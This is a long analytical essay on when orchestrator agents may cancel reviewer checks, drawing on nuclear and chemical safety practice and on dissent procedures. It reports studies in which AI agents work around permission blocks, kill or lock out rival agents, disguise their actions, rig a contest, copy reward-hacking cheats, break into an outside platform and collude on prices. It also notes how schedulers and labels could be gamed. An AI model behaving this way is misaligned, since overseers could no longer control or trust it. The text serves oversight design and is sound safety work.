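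A sandbox's boundary only roughly separates what can be undone from what can't. An agent may be allowed to delete files inside its folder, and the loss is permanent if nobody has saved another copy. A step can also become harder to undo over time, as when new orders make an old backup harder to restore. A pipeline that lets a step proceed because it can be undone should therefore set a deadline for the missing check, and undo the step if no verdict arrives in time.

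If a checker fails while an irreversible step is waiting, the pipeline can ask a person to approve the step, but that may not be a strong replacement for the check. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of Claude Code's manual permission requests. Most of those requests may well be harmless, but someone used to accepting them could easily accept a dangerous one. The request should at least show that the usual check didn't finish, so that the person doesn't assume the action passed it.

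## Should an agent be able to cancel another agent's work?

An orchestrator can cancel a check deliberately, whereas a crash or a timeout removes one by accident. The orchestrator is often responsible for delivering the result that the check might reject.

### The orchestrator's conflict of interest

Suppose the online shop judges its orchestrator by how many tasks it completes and how fast. In the migration example, reviewer C can only lower that score. If C approves, the migration runs nine minutes later, and if C objects, the task stays unfinished. Cancelling C improves the score unless someone later notices the missing customers and traces them to this run.

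A later penalty can remove the advantage, but it has to be large. Let *R* be the credit for a completed task, *c* the credit lost by waiting for C, and *q* the probability that C finds a fault. A rejected task earns nothing. If the orchestrator cancels C and the script is faulty, the shop traces the fault to the run with probability *s* and subtracts *L* from the score. Waiting then earns (1 − *q*)*R* − *c* on average, and cancelling earns *R* − *qsL*, so waiting is better only if

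*L* > (*R* + *c*/*q*) / *s*.

If a completed task earns 1 point, waiting subtracts 0.05 points, C finds a fault 2% of the time and the shop traces half of the faults, the penalty must exceed 7 points for waiting to score better than cancelling. Giving full credit whenever C finds a real fault would lower that threshold only to 5 points. If the shop never penalizes the orchestrator for later faults, cancelling always scores better.

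A developer who tries several versions of an orchestrator and keeps the fastest may end up with one that cancels reviewers early, without any ill intent. An AI model trained for speed could learn the same habit. Anthropic reports that its Opus 5 model tried to get around restrictions during internal use in fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies. These attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any separate goal.

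Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models describes a case similar to cancelling a reviewer. A user had said it was extremely important to get the automatic tests in order that day. One code change needed two approvals because an agent had written it. Following a note it had saved in an earlier session, the model tried to record the user as the author, which would have reduced the requirement to one approval, but a permission check stopped it. Anthropic found 9 cases among 886 everyday uses, about 1%, in which the model worked around a block instead of stopping. At that rate, a pipeline that runs hundreds of tasks a day would regularly produce such cases.

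### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic also tested what agents do when they can stop each other and have reason to. It assigned three copies of one model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language. The agents had administrator rights and at first didn't know about one another. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each for four hours.

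With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They ended each other's processes, revoked each other's access and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on at the end.

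Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. However, Anthropic also counted an episode as a truce if one agent locked the others out and later reversed it, so the 98% includes some episodes in which an agent interfered with the others' work.

Cancelling another agent's work can seem justified to the agent doing it. In its recorded reasoning, an agent running Mythos Preview considered removing the others' access. It weighed the possible harm to real colleagues against an endless conflict that would leave the server unusable. An orchestrator could similarly justify cancelling a slow reviewer's work by arguing that the reviewer is holding everybody up.

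A truce didn't always give users what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest program. The agent assigned Rust proposed measurements that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust. The other two agents accepted defeat and dropped their tasks. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, points out that two of the three users lost their projects because of an agreement they had no part in. A pipeline could fail in the same way if a reviewer agreed to withdraw so that the author could meet a deadline.

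The commentary also warns against treating the 98% as a forecast, because Anthropic deliberately assigned conflicting tasks and granted administrator rights, two conditions that rarely occur together in ordinary use. The experiment shows how such conflicts develop, but not how often they arise.

### Cancelling work to free shared computers

Agents can also stop each other even when their tasks don't conflict. In one case, a faulty setup started Mythos 5 agents on mathematics problems in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many killed the other agents there and tried to avoid being killed.

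In June 2026, a researcher described a smaller case in which a coding agent cancelled two other agents' experiments to free processors they all shared. That researcher's post is the only source, so the case is weak evidence of how often this happens. But the problem is plausible, because an agent short of processors can usually see how much capacity another job is using but not how much its result matters to the person who ordered it, so a 14-minute replay of a migration would look like an obvious job to cancel.

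### Why other agents may not step in

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that another agent will notice the gap and run the missing test if an orchestrator cancels a reviewer. The study compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided a programming task among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Anthropic model.

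In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was required to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the minimum for 95%, would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

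Teams chose less safely than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the teams' program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' program did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two other models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will behave on another.

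Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They used another model to check the records of the sepsis runs for three behaviours: whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams did, but only 4 points more after adjusting for these behaviours. The link was weaker in the news task.

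Staying within an assigned task is often right, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work can do damage. But it means a pipeline shouldn't count on the remaining agents to replace a cancelled check. Agents A and B had instructions to read the script and run the unit tests, and neither had a reason to replay the migration.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap, even though each coder needed a reviewer's approval before a part counted as finished. In the sepsis task, results were similar whether separate agents, other coders or the manager did the reviewing. Telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system didn't reliably help either, nor did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. So protecting reviewers from cancellation won't be enough if nobody is responsible for the finished system.

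Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed it to change any file. The share of sepsis cases caught rose by 26 points over an ordinary team, although the effect varied between models. Combining the lead with a written safety specification that the manager gave to every coder was the most reliable arrangement and raised the share by 32 points. In a separate test, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. An ethics lead from outside the normal chain of delegation brought teams using Opus 4.1 above the level of a single agent.

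These findings support giving a checker authority over the whole result, and the consulting test suggests that the checker can exercise that authority from outside the author's chain of command. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test what happens when a manager can cancel the lead.

### How cheating and warnings spread

Cancelling a checker can also deprive other agents of its warnings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The only way to pass was to cheat by writing code to fit the test, which the instructions forbade.

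Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Agents in teams could see each other's earlier submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

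Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The record probably showed agents how to cheat as well as making cheating seem allowed, because it contained working code that passed the test. A pipeline may need to hide rejected work from later agents as well as block it.

Warnings worked better when they came early. When an honest agent used the team chat to name the faulty test and repeat the rule, 18 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the warning. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label. In networks of 256 agents, warnings kept the cheating rate at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent.

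This counts against letting other agents build on a result while its check is still running. Even if the pipeline can undo the original step after a late objection, it may not be able to undo what other agents have copied from it. Vaid studied cheating on tests, not cancellation, so it is only a guess that orchestrators would copy one another's decisions to cancel reviewers. A shared log that marks runs with cancelled reviewers as successful would give them the same kind of example.

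Agents don't always raise a warning. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses a group of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Will Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. Some had reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents. A reviewer trained this way might also accept cancellation too readily.

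### Separating the power to cancel

One protection is to give agents separate credentials, the keys and accounts that determine what each may do. If the orchestrator's credentials allow it to start C but not to stop C, it can't drop the check to save time. Somebody has to maintain these permissions, and they will sometimes interfere with legitimate cleanup. C should also run on a machine where the orchestrator has no administrator rights, because otherwise it could end C's process directly.

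The restriction has to cover replacements too. Suppose each reviewer independently catches a fault 90% of the time. If an orchestrator may cancel a reviewer that is about to object and start another, up to three in all, the chance that one of them approves the faulty change is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, instead of 10%. A replacement should therefore receive the previous reviewer's unfinished findings, and those findings should stay on record even if the replacement approves the change.

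If the author's orchestrator can't cancel a reviewer, something else must be able to stop the reviewer if it gets stuck. That could be a neutral scheduler, a separate program that allocates processors and enforces time limits set before the run. If C normally takes 14 minutes and gets stuck once in 50 runs, a 40-minute limit adds about half a minute per run on average, not counting the time to repeat the check. A scheduler would also have prevented one agent from taking processors from another's experiments.

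Schedulers also have weaknesses. In another Anthropic experiment, agents sharing a job queue flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the queue accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. A scheduler therefore needs to limit the number of requests from each agent. It also relies on labels to tell checks from spare copies. An orchestrator that writes the labels could label C a spare, so the developer should set them before the work starts.

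Telling agents about each other takes fewer resources. In the conflict over the server, agents that realized the others were just following different instructions could stop fighting and ask for a person to step in. But agents that communicate can also make deals. When Anthropic gave agents selling the same product a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. An author and a reviewer that can talk privately might similarly agree to approve the work, so communicating through a record that others can read would be safer.

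The table shows one way to divide these powers in the migration example. The gate is a separate program in front of the database, like the one Khan tested for blocking late writes.

| Who | Can stop the migration | Can stop reviewer C | Can let the migration run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Yes | Only by asking the scheduler | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes, by objecting | Can report that it can't finish | No |
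| Scheduler | Yes | Yes, at the time limit or if C is causing harm | No |
| Gate | Yes | No | Yes, once it has C's approval of the current script |

The orchestrator can still ask for C to end, but it gains little by asking because that no longer gets the migration through. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) argues for a similar division on a larger scale, with different institutions holding different powers over the agents that trade and negotiate for people.

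The division takes time, and the extra programs can fail too. It is probably excessive for a pipeline that drafts internal memos, where an orchestrator that cancels a reviewer too early does little harm beyond making the memo worse.

### Stopping runaway agents

An obvious objection to barring agents from stopping other agents is that a runaway agent could do a great deal of damage before a person notices. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, let twenty researchers interact with live agents for two weeks and recorded destructive actions and uncontrolled use of resources. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, estimates that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents.

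Hierarchy can also prevent conflicts. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes that an orchestrator with real control could have chosen one programming language at the start, so the three agents would have had no conflict over it. But giving an agent a leadership title isn't enough. When Anthropic told groups of agents that built a computer game to take assignments from a "CEO" agent, the instruction made little difference. The commentary attributes this to the CEO's lack of real power, such as the ability to cancel work or control a budget.

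The objection is right that safety stops should stay quick, even when they stop a reviewer. But permission to stop a reviewer doesn't have to include permission to proceed without its verdict. If the orchestrator has C stopped in an emergency, the gate still blocks the migration, so a needless stop only causes a delay and a repeated check.

For such emergencies, the orchestrator could have a separate command that pauses C immediately, keeps its findings and alerts the scheduler, which decides whether C may resume. An orchestrator could misuse this command to delay a reviewer, but not to obtain an approval.

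The stopping mechanism should also work without the agents' agreement. Anderson cites research showing that agents that accept correction individually can resist it as a group. Controls around the agents can make a large difference. *How to control an agent swarm* (Krishnan, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that adding ChatGPT's normal software and instructions made its models more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. A scheduler that can withdraw an agent's credentials and end its processes can act even if the orchestrator doesn't recognise that something has gone wrong, and it can stop the orchestrator too.

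## What do other safety-critical fields require before a check is switched off?

Chemical plants and nuclear reactors depend on automatic checks that someone occasionally has to switch off, usually to test or repair them. Over several decades, their engineers and regulators have worked out who may do this, for how long, and what must protect the plant in the meantime. Some organisations also have formal procedures for answering a specialist's objection, and the European Union has written rules for how people supervise AI systems.

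### Bypassing a safety system in a chemical plant

A chemical plant usually has one system that runs the process and a separate safety system that shuts the process down if, for example, the pressure in a tank rises too high. A bypass deliberately disables part of the safety system. Instrumentation Tools, a website for engineers, lists testing, maintenance and startup among the reasons for a bypass. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats IEC 61511, the international standard for these safety systems, as good practice in *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*.

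Schneider Electric, which sells such systems, reproduces the standard's main clauses on bypasses:

- The plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that substitute measures are in place and reduce the risk enough.
- Operators must know what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before removing it, and how long it may last.
- The plant must review this information regularly and train its operators to manage the bypass switches.

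Kenexis, a safety consultancy, stresses that a bypass needs both a time limit and a substitute safeguard. For example, suppose the pressure in a tank would rise dangerously about once in 10 years, and the safety system stops 99 out of 100 such events. An accident then happens about once in 1,000 years. During a bypass with no substitute, the rate rises to once in 10 years, so the bypass adds as much risk in less than four days as a year of normal operation. If an operator watches the pressure gauge instead and would react in time nine times out of ten, it takes about five weeks to add that much risk.

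Plants commonly keep bypass switches behind a key or password, require a supervisor's approval, and log each bypass so that the next shift knows about it.

### Silencing an alarm for a while

An alarm alerts an operator to something that needs attention, whereas a safety system acts by itself. *From managing to optimizing alarms*, a magazine article from the International Society of Automation, describes control-room operators facing overwhelming numbers of alarms. Some alarms stay on for more than 24 hours because equipment is broken or out of service, according to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021). An operator who has to ignore a useless alarm all day may miss one that signals a real problem.

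ISA's alarm standard, ISA-18.2, lets operators "shelve" an alarm, which hides it until the software brings it back. In the control system described in WinCC OA's *Alarm shelving and suppression*, only users with a particular permission can shelve an alarm, the software logs who did it, and a dashboard shows how many alarms are shelved. The count matters because the number of hidden alarms can slowly grow even though each decision to shelve one may look reasonable.

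The standard also has separate clauses on monitoring and auditing the whole alarm system. ISA explains that an effective system can deteriorate as sensors and process conditions change. Siemens adds that alarm settings may differ between operators if nobody controls changes.

Shelving hides the message, but the sensor keeps measuring. In the migration example, that would be like muting reviewer C's progress reports while C kept working, whereas cancelling C is more like removing the sensor.

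### Taking a reactor channel out of service

A nuclear reactor has several protection channels that measure the same quantity, such as pressure, with separate sensors. If enough channels detect danger, the reactor shuts down automatically. The plant's technical specifications set the conditions under which the reactor may keep running when a channel isn't working.

A document published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a reactor with four such channels. Operators can bypass a channel for testing or maintenance with a key-operated switch, but only one channel at a time. The control room may have only one key, and an alarm and lights show which channel is off.

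The time limits are often only hours long. The NRC has published specifications for two nuclear plants that show how such limits work. One plant let operators take a channel out of service for up to four hours for a required test. The other allowed such a test only if another working channel in the same group was monitoring the same quantity.

Operators may have to put a broken channel into a "tripped" state, in which it counts as a permanent vote for the protective action. In a 1992 filing published by the NRC, one plant described its rules for the channels that trigger an isolation, which closes valves to seal off part of the plant. If tripping a broken channel wouldn't itself cause an isolation, operators had 12 hours to trip it for some functions. If it would, they had six hours to repair the channel or take the further action the specifications required.

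Tripping and bypassing a channel have opposite effects on safety. Suppose a reactor shuts down when any two of its four channels detect danger, and each channel independently misses 1% of dangerous events.

| State of the fourth channel | Signals needed for a shutdown | Dangerous events missed, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Two of four | 4 |
| Bypassed | Two of the other three | 298 |
| Tripped | One of the other three | 1 |

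Bypassing one of the reactor's four channels makes a missed event about 75 times as likely as when all four work. Tripping the channel makes a missed event less likely than when all four work, but a single false signal from another channel then shuts down the reactor. For an orchestrator, ignoring a reviewer that doesn't answer is like bypassing a channel, and counting the missing answer as an objection is like tripping it.

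Time limits differ between systems and change over time. An NRC notice proposed allowing one of a plant's containment spray units to be out of service for up to seven days instead of 72 hours. A proposal by TSTF (2002), an industry task force on technical specifications, used probabilistic risk analyses to set the times allowed for testing and repairing reactor protection channels. Such analyses need failure rates for each component, and developers may not have these for the reviewers in their pipelines.

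### Formal dissent at NASA

In 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had worried during the flight that debris had damaged a wing, but managers didn't pursue their requests for images of it. In *Dissenting Opinions*, NASA's safety office acknowledges that decision-makers in some past tragedies never heard technically sound objections.

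The board that investigated the accident recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for a programme's schedule or cost. An orchestrator that controls its own reviewers lacks this separation, since it may gain from finishing sooner. NASA adopted a version of the recommendation for all its programmes, and the technical authorities now also guide employees through the agency's procedure for formal dissent. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, describe the steps:

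1. An employee who believes that a decision is seriously wrong notifies the technical authority.
2. The two sides agree on what the disagreement is about.
3. Each side explains the risks and effects of the decision as it sees them, and identifies the specific points in dispute.
4. A manager decides. If there is still no consensus, the dissenter can appeal to successively higher levels, up to the head of NASA.

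NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* describes an older version of the procedure, in which a representative of each view approved the memorandum sent to the next level of management. A similar rule could have helped the medical agents studied by Zhu and colleagues, whose summarizing agent sometimes left out a correct minority view.

Hyde and colleagues warn that the mere threat of a formal dissent can also delay a decision. More often, though, they see people keep arguing after a decision without anyone filing the dissent that would force a resolution.

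### Differing opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC has had a programme for its staff's objections since 1980. It covers positions the agency has already adopted, and a separate "non-concurrence" process covers documents still in draft. The NRC (2023) directive sets out duties in more detail than the slides by Hyde and colleagues.

| | NASA | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the objection | The technical authority gathers the evidence from both sides | A panel, normally of three, that should exclude anyone who helped form the disputed position |
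| Who must answer | A manager, then higher levels on appeal | The head of the responsible office, in writing and with reasons |
| Last appeal | NASA's Administrator | The NRC's executive director or its commissioners |
| Record | The technical authority ensures that the outcome is documented | The case file, kept for 30 years |
| Work in the meantime | May continue, at the project manager's risk | May continue, since the agency's position still stands |

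The person who objects can suggest members for the NRC's panel, which should normally include one of the people suggested. The panel's findings don't bind the official who decides, but that official has to explain the decision clearly enough for an outsider to understand it. An objector who loses still has to do any assigned work that follows from the decision. If an objection appears to involve an immediate danger to the public, senior officials are supposed to act on it without waiting for the usual timetable.

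The 2023 directive set a target of 135 business days for resolving a case. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the new target is 11 to 21 days. A screening tool now ranks each objection by its importance to safety, and the staff assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish. Congress had asked that any delay be proportionate to the importance of the objection, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank, had recommended much the same.

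In two trials of the faster process for draft documents, the NRC averaged 7.5 days, compared with 59 historically. The trials suggest that much of the old delay was avoidable, but two cases are too few to tell whether the decisions are as good as before. Ranking an objection before anyone has investigated it can also place a serious problem too low. In the migration example, an early report from C that the script "removes some customer rows" might have received a low rank, because the script was meant to remove duplicate rows.

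### Do the dissent procedures work?

There is little evidence of how many bad decisions these procedures have prevented. Harrison (2018) noted in an internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, that NASA had no performance measure beyond questions in its staff surveys. Harrison also explained that counting cases doesn't help, because a rise could mean either that decisions have got worse or that staff feel safer objecting.

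*Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (NRC, 2002) provides the best evidence that some objections improve decisions. A review panel read all 47 cases since 1994 and found that 13 had made contributions worth recognising. At least two had led to better regulatory decisions. The panel consisted of five NRC managers and a union representative, so the agency was largely judging its own programme.

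People who had used the programme were less positive. In the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000), 11 of the 21 users who gave an opinion thought it was ineffective. One case had been open for about nine years. In another, according to the person who filed it, a panel member had to check their own calculations.

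Fear of retaliation may also keep objections from reaching the programme. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) reported that only 68% of staff surveyed in 2015 said they could raise any concern without such fear. The agents that Mansuri and colleagues tested also withheld their dissent, although agents have no careers to protect. An open channel for objections therefore doesn't ensure that anyone will use it.

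### Logs, stop buttons and double confirmation in EU law

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people monitor how the system operates and identify situations in which it may create a risk. The Act doesn't specifically require a record of each cancelled check, but a cancellation that allowed a harmful action is probably the kind of event the logs are meant to capture.

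Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can supervise it effectively. Supervisors must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. They must also be aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output. The safe state matters because a program can report a cancellation while one of its tools is still about to change a database, as Khan's tests of agent frameworks showed.

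The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it, and the logs must record who they were. EU or national lawmakers can waive the double confirmation for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so the rule may not apply in some of the situations where a false match would do the most harm.

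As with AI reviewers, a second confirmation adds much less if both people tend to make the same mistakes, as they easily could when looking at the same blurred photograph.

These duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed them through a law that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives the new dates:

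- **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and border management.
- **2 August 2028** for AI used as a safety component in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The online shop's migration agent would probably fall outside these rules, while a pipeline that ranks job applicants would probably fall within them.

### From a few channels to thousands of checks

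In industrial plants and reactors, an authorized person switches a check off for a limited time, while another safeguard provides protection and the disabled check stays visible. If the time runs out, operators must repair the check or move the facility to a safer state. Dissent procedures usually let work continue, but a named official must answer the objection, and the answer stays on file.

The time limits don't suit agent pipelines well. A pressure sensor detects an event that could happen at any moment but rarely does. If a dangerous rise happens once in 10 years, the chance of one during a four-hour bypass is about 1 in 22,000. Reviewer C, however, examines one particular migration that the shop intends to run. If the migration runs while C is cancelled, C gives no protection, however short the gap. Holding the action until the check has finished, a form of failing closed, is therefore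 closer to what these fields require than any fixed number of hours.

AI agent pipelines can also involve far more checks than nuclear regulation does. According to Nuclear News, the NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and about ten or fewer lead to a formal objection. If a company's pipelines cancelled 5,000 checks a day and a person needed one minute to approve each cancellation, the approvals would take about 83 hours a day, the work of more than ten people. Those people would probably start approving requests without reading them, and the company would lose much of the time that cancelling was meant to save.

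Alarm management is a better comparison, because control room operators also get more signals than they can handle. Engineers can decide in advance that an alarm is meaningless in a certain state, such as a low-flow alarm when the pump is switched off. The software then suppresses the alarm whenever the plant is in that state. A person approves the rule once instead of approving each use, and audits can show whether the rule suppresses too much.

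This works because a sensor can confirm whether the pump is off. Software can't so easily confirm whether a reviewer is a spare copy, because that depends on what evidence the reviewer examined and how it might fail. Even if only one in 1,000 of those 5,000 daily cancellations stopped a reviewer that was about to find a serious fault, the company would miss five serious faults a day.

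## When should a cancellation be logged, and when should a person approve it?

A company whose pipelines cancel thousands of checks a day can't ask a person about each one, but it can't safely ignore them all. There is no established standard for deciding which ones need attention. The proposal below uses four questions about the unfinished work to assign each cancellation to one of four levels of control. Some of the questions rest on good evidence and others mainly on reasoning, and nobody has tested the whole scheme.

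Developers already sort agents' actions in a similar way. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that blocks forbidden actions, allows known low-risk ones and sends only the rest to a person for approval. It classifies actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The proposal extends this idea from actions to cancelling the checks on them.

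### Four questions about the unfinished work

1. Is the work a copy or a check?
2. Could its result change or reopen the decision?
3. Can anyone undo the action that depends on it?
4. Does whoever cancels it gain from silence?

The distinction between copies and checks has the strongest support, which comes from proofs about how many matching replies are enough. AI agents fit the assumptions of those proofs less well because they often share errors, so developers should look at what evidence each worker uses, not just count workers. When in doubt, they should label the work a check, because cancelling a check mislabelled as a copy can lose an objection, while running an unneeded copy to the end wastes a few minutes.

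A result can be a reason to reopen a decision even if it can't change the vote, as C's list of missing customers would have been. The test is therefore what a responsible person would do on seeing the result. In a study by He and colleagues, the minority was right in about a quarter of split votes, which is good evidence that dissent can be worth a second look. However, the agents in that study were answering questions, and the share may be different for code reviews.

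Whether an action can be undone matters because expected-value formulas usually leave out lasting damage. Fareed's rule for early starts excludes irreversible steps for this reason. But not every irreversible action deserves a delay. A clumsy sentence in an email to a colleague does little harm, even though the email can't be recalled. Anthropic has used a scale from 0 to 10 that combines reversibility with the amount of harm. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The shop's migration is serious by that measure.

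The question about gaining from silence has the weakest evidence. An orchestrator scored on speed benefits when a slow reviewer is cancelled, and Anthropic found one of its models working around blocks in about 1% of everyday uses. But nobody seems to have measured how often orchestrators cancel reviewers for their own advantage. The reasons for asking the question are mainly the incentives and the practice in other fields of separating safety decisions from schedules. The question applies to people too, since a manager with a deadline may gain as much from C's silence as the orchestrator does.

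### Four levels of control

| Level | What the pipeline does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Cancels the work and adds one to a running total | The work is an interchangeable copy without side effects |
| Log | Cancels the work and writes a full record | The work is a check, but it is unlikely to reopen the decision, or someone can still undo the action cheaply |
| Hold | Makes the irreversible step wait until the check ends | The check could reopen a decision that may do serious, lasting harm |
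| Approve | Cancels the check only if a person agrees | The reviewer has already objected to such a step, or someone who gains from silence wants to go ahead without the verdict |

The next table applies the questions to some typical cases.

| Unfinished work | Copy or check? | Could it reopen the decision? | Can anyone undo the action? | Who gains from silence? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
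| Second copy of a hedged read | Copy | No | There is nothing to undo | Nobody | Count |
| Four votes out of nine, after five agents gave the same answer to a factual question | Check | Unlikely | Yes, by correcting the answer | The orchestrator, slightly | Log |
| A slow reviewer of a draft memo | Check | Yes | Yes, by editing the memo | The orchestrator, slightly | Log |
| Reviewer C, still replaying the migration | Check | Yes | No, or only with losses | The orchestrator | Hold |
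| Reviewer C, after reporting missing customers | Check | It already has | No, or only with losses | The orchestrator and the script's author | Approve |

Cancelling surplus votes belongs at the log level only if those votes would bring no new evidence. If one of the four remaining agents had access to a different database, its answer could reopen the decision, and the pipeline should treat it like C.

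A hold doesn't involve a person unless something goes wrong. The migration waits nine minutes, C reports, and the pipeline continues or stops. If C reaches its time limit without a verdict, the scheduler can restart it, but a person must approve going ahead without a verdict.

Once reviewer C has objected, the main danger is that the orchestrator cancels it, starts a new reviewer and gets an approval. A person who isn't responsible for meeting the deadline should therefore see the objection before it is discarded. An objection to a draft memo doesn't need a person's review, since the pipeline can attach it to the draft.

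*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that sorting actions into very coarse categories blocks safe ones, while very fine categories become a burden to maintain. A developer could reasonably start with a short list of actions that always cause a hold, such as deleting customer records, sending money or publishing something, and add to it after near misses.

### What a full log records

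A log entry should let someone who wasn't there understand what the pipeline gave up and what it did next. Six fields are probably enough. The right-hand column fills them in for C with invented details.

| Field | Entry for reviewer C |
|---|---|
| Who cancelled | The orchestrator |
| Why | Quorum reached: two approvals are enough |
| Tally at the time | Two approvals, no objections, one reviewer unfinished |
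| Partial output | Replay still running; the customer table had 48,210 rows before the script's first step and 47,966 after it |
| Proof that the work stopped | The program running C confirmed the stop; a separate monitor saw no activity from C for the next minute |
| Action taken without it | Version 3 of the migration script, run on the live database at minute 5 |

The partial output is the most valuable field in this case because it shows that the script has removed 244 rows from the copy. The number alone doesn't prove that anything went wrong, because the script was meant to remove duplicates, but someone who saw it might well have asked whose rows they were. Saving the output only for later would have helped the shop find the cause, but it wouldn't have prevented the loss of customers. The pipeline should therefore read partial output before it cancels a check, and raise the cancellation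 to a hold if the output contains a warning.

The tally has to include unfinished reviewers, because "two approvals, no objections" looks unanimous even if a third reviewer never finished and might have objected. The reason for each cancellation also matters, because it affects the remedy. If most cancellations come from time limits, the limits may be too short, and if most come from the budget, somebody has to decide whether the checks are worth more money.

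Abak's draft offers useful rules for proving that the work stopped. Each order to stop should carry a fixed identifier, so that the orchestrator's record and C's confirmation can be matched to the same order. The program that receives the order should be able to report that it applied the order, refused it, found that it had no effect, or could not determine the result. If the deadline passes without a reply, the log should record that, because a blank field is ambiguous. If C has work on several machines, the pipeline should list them before it collects replies. Otherwise it may list only the machines that answered and report complete success.

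Abak also defines an independent observer strictly. The party whose claim the observer is meant to confirm must not control the observer's authority or how it writes records. A different program name or signing key isn't enough. By that standard, an orchestrator's own note that C has stopped is weak evidence, and the scheduler or another separate program should keep the log. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants something similar. His principles call for "tamper-proof human readable evidence" of every meaningful action a model takes, according to *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026).

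C works on real customer data, so a full log of its partial output may contain names and addresses. The log should store row counts and error messages instead where those are enough. Full logs also take a long time to read, even though storing them costs little, so cancelled copies are only counted. A weekly total for each type of work takes seconds to read, and a sudden rise may mean that somebody has started to label checks as copies.

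### How much a finished check is worth

Suppose 2% of the shop's migrations are defective, and A and B together miss 20% of those but never object to a sound migration. Of 100,000 migrations, A and B would approve 98,000 sound ones and 400 defective ones. If C catches 90% of those 400 and never raises a false alarm, letting it finish stops a defective migration in 360 out of 98,400 cases, or about one in 273.

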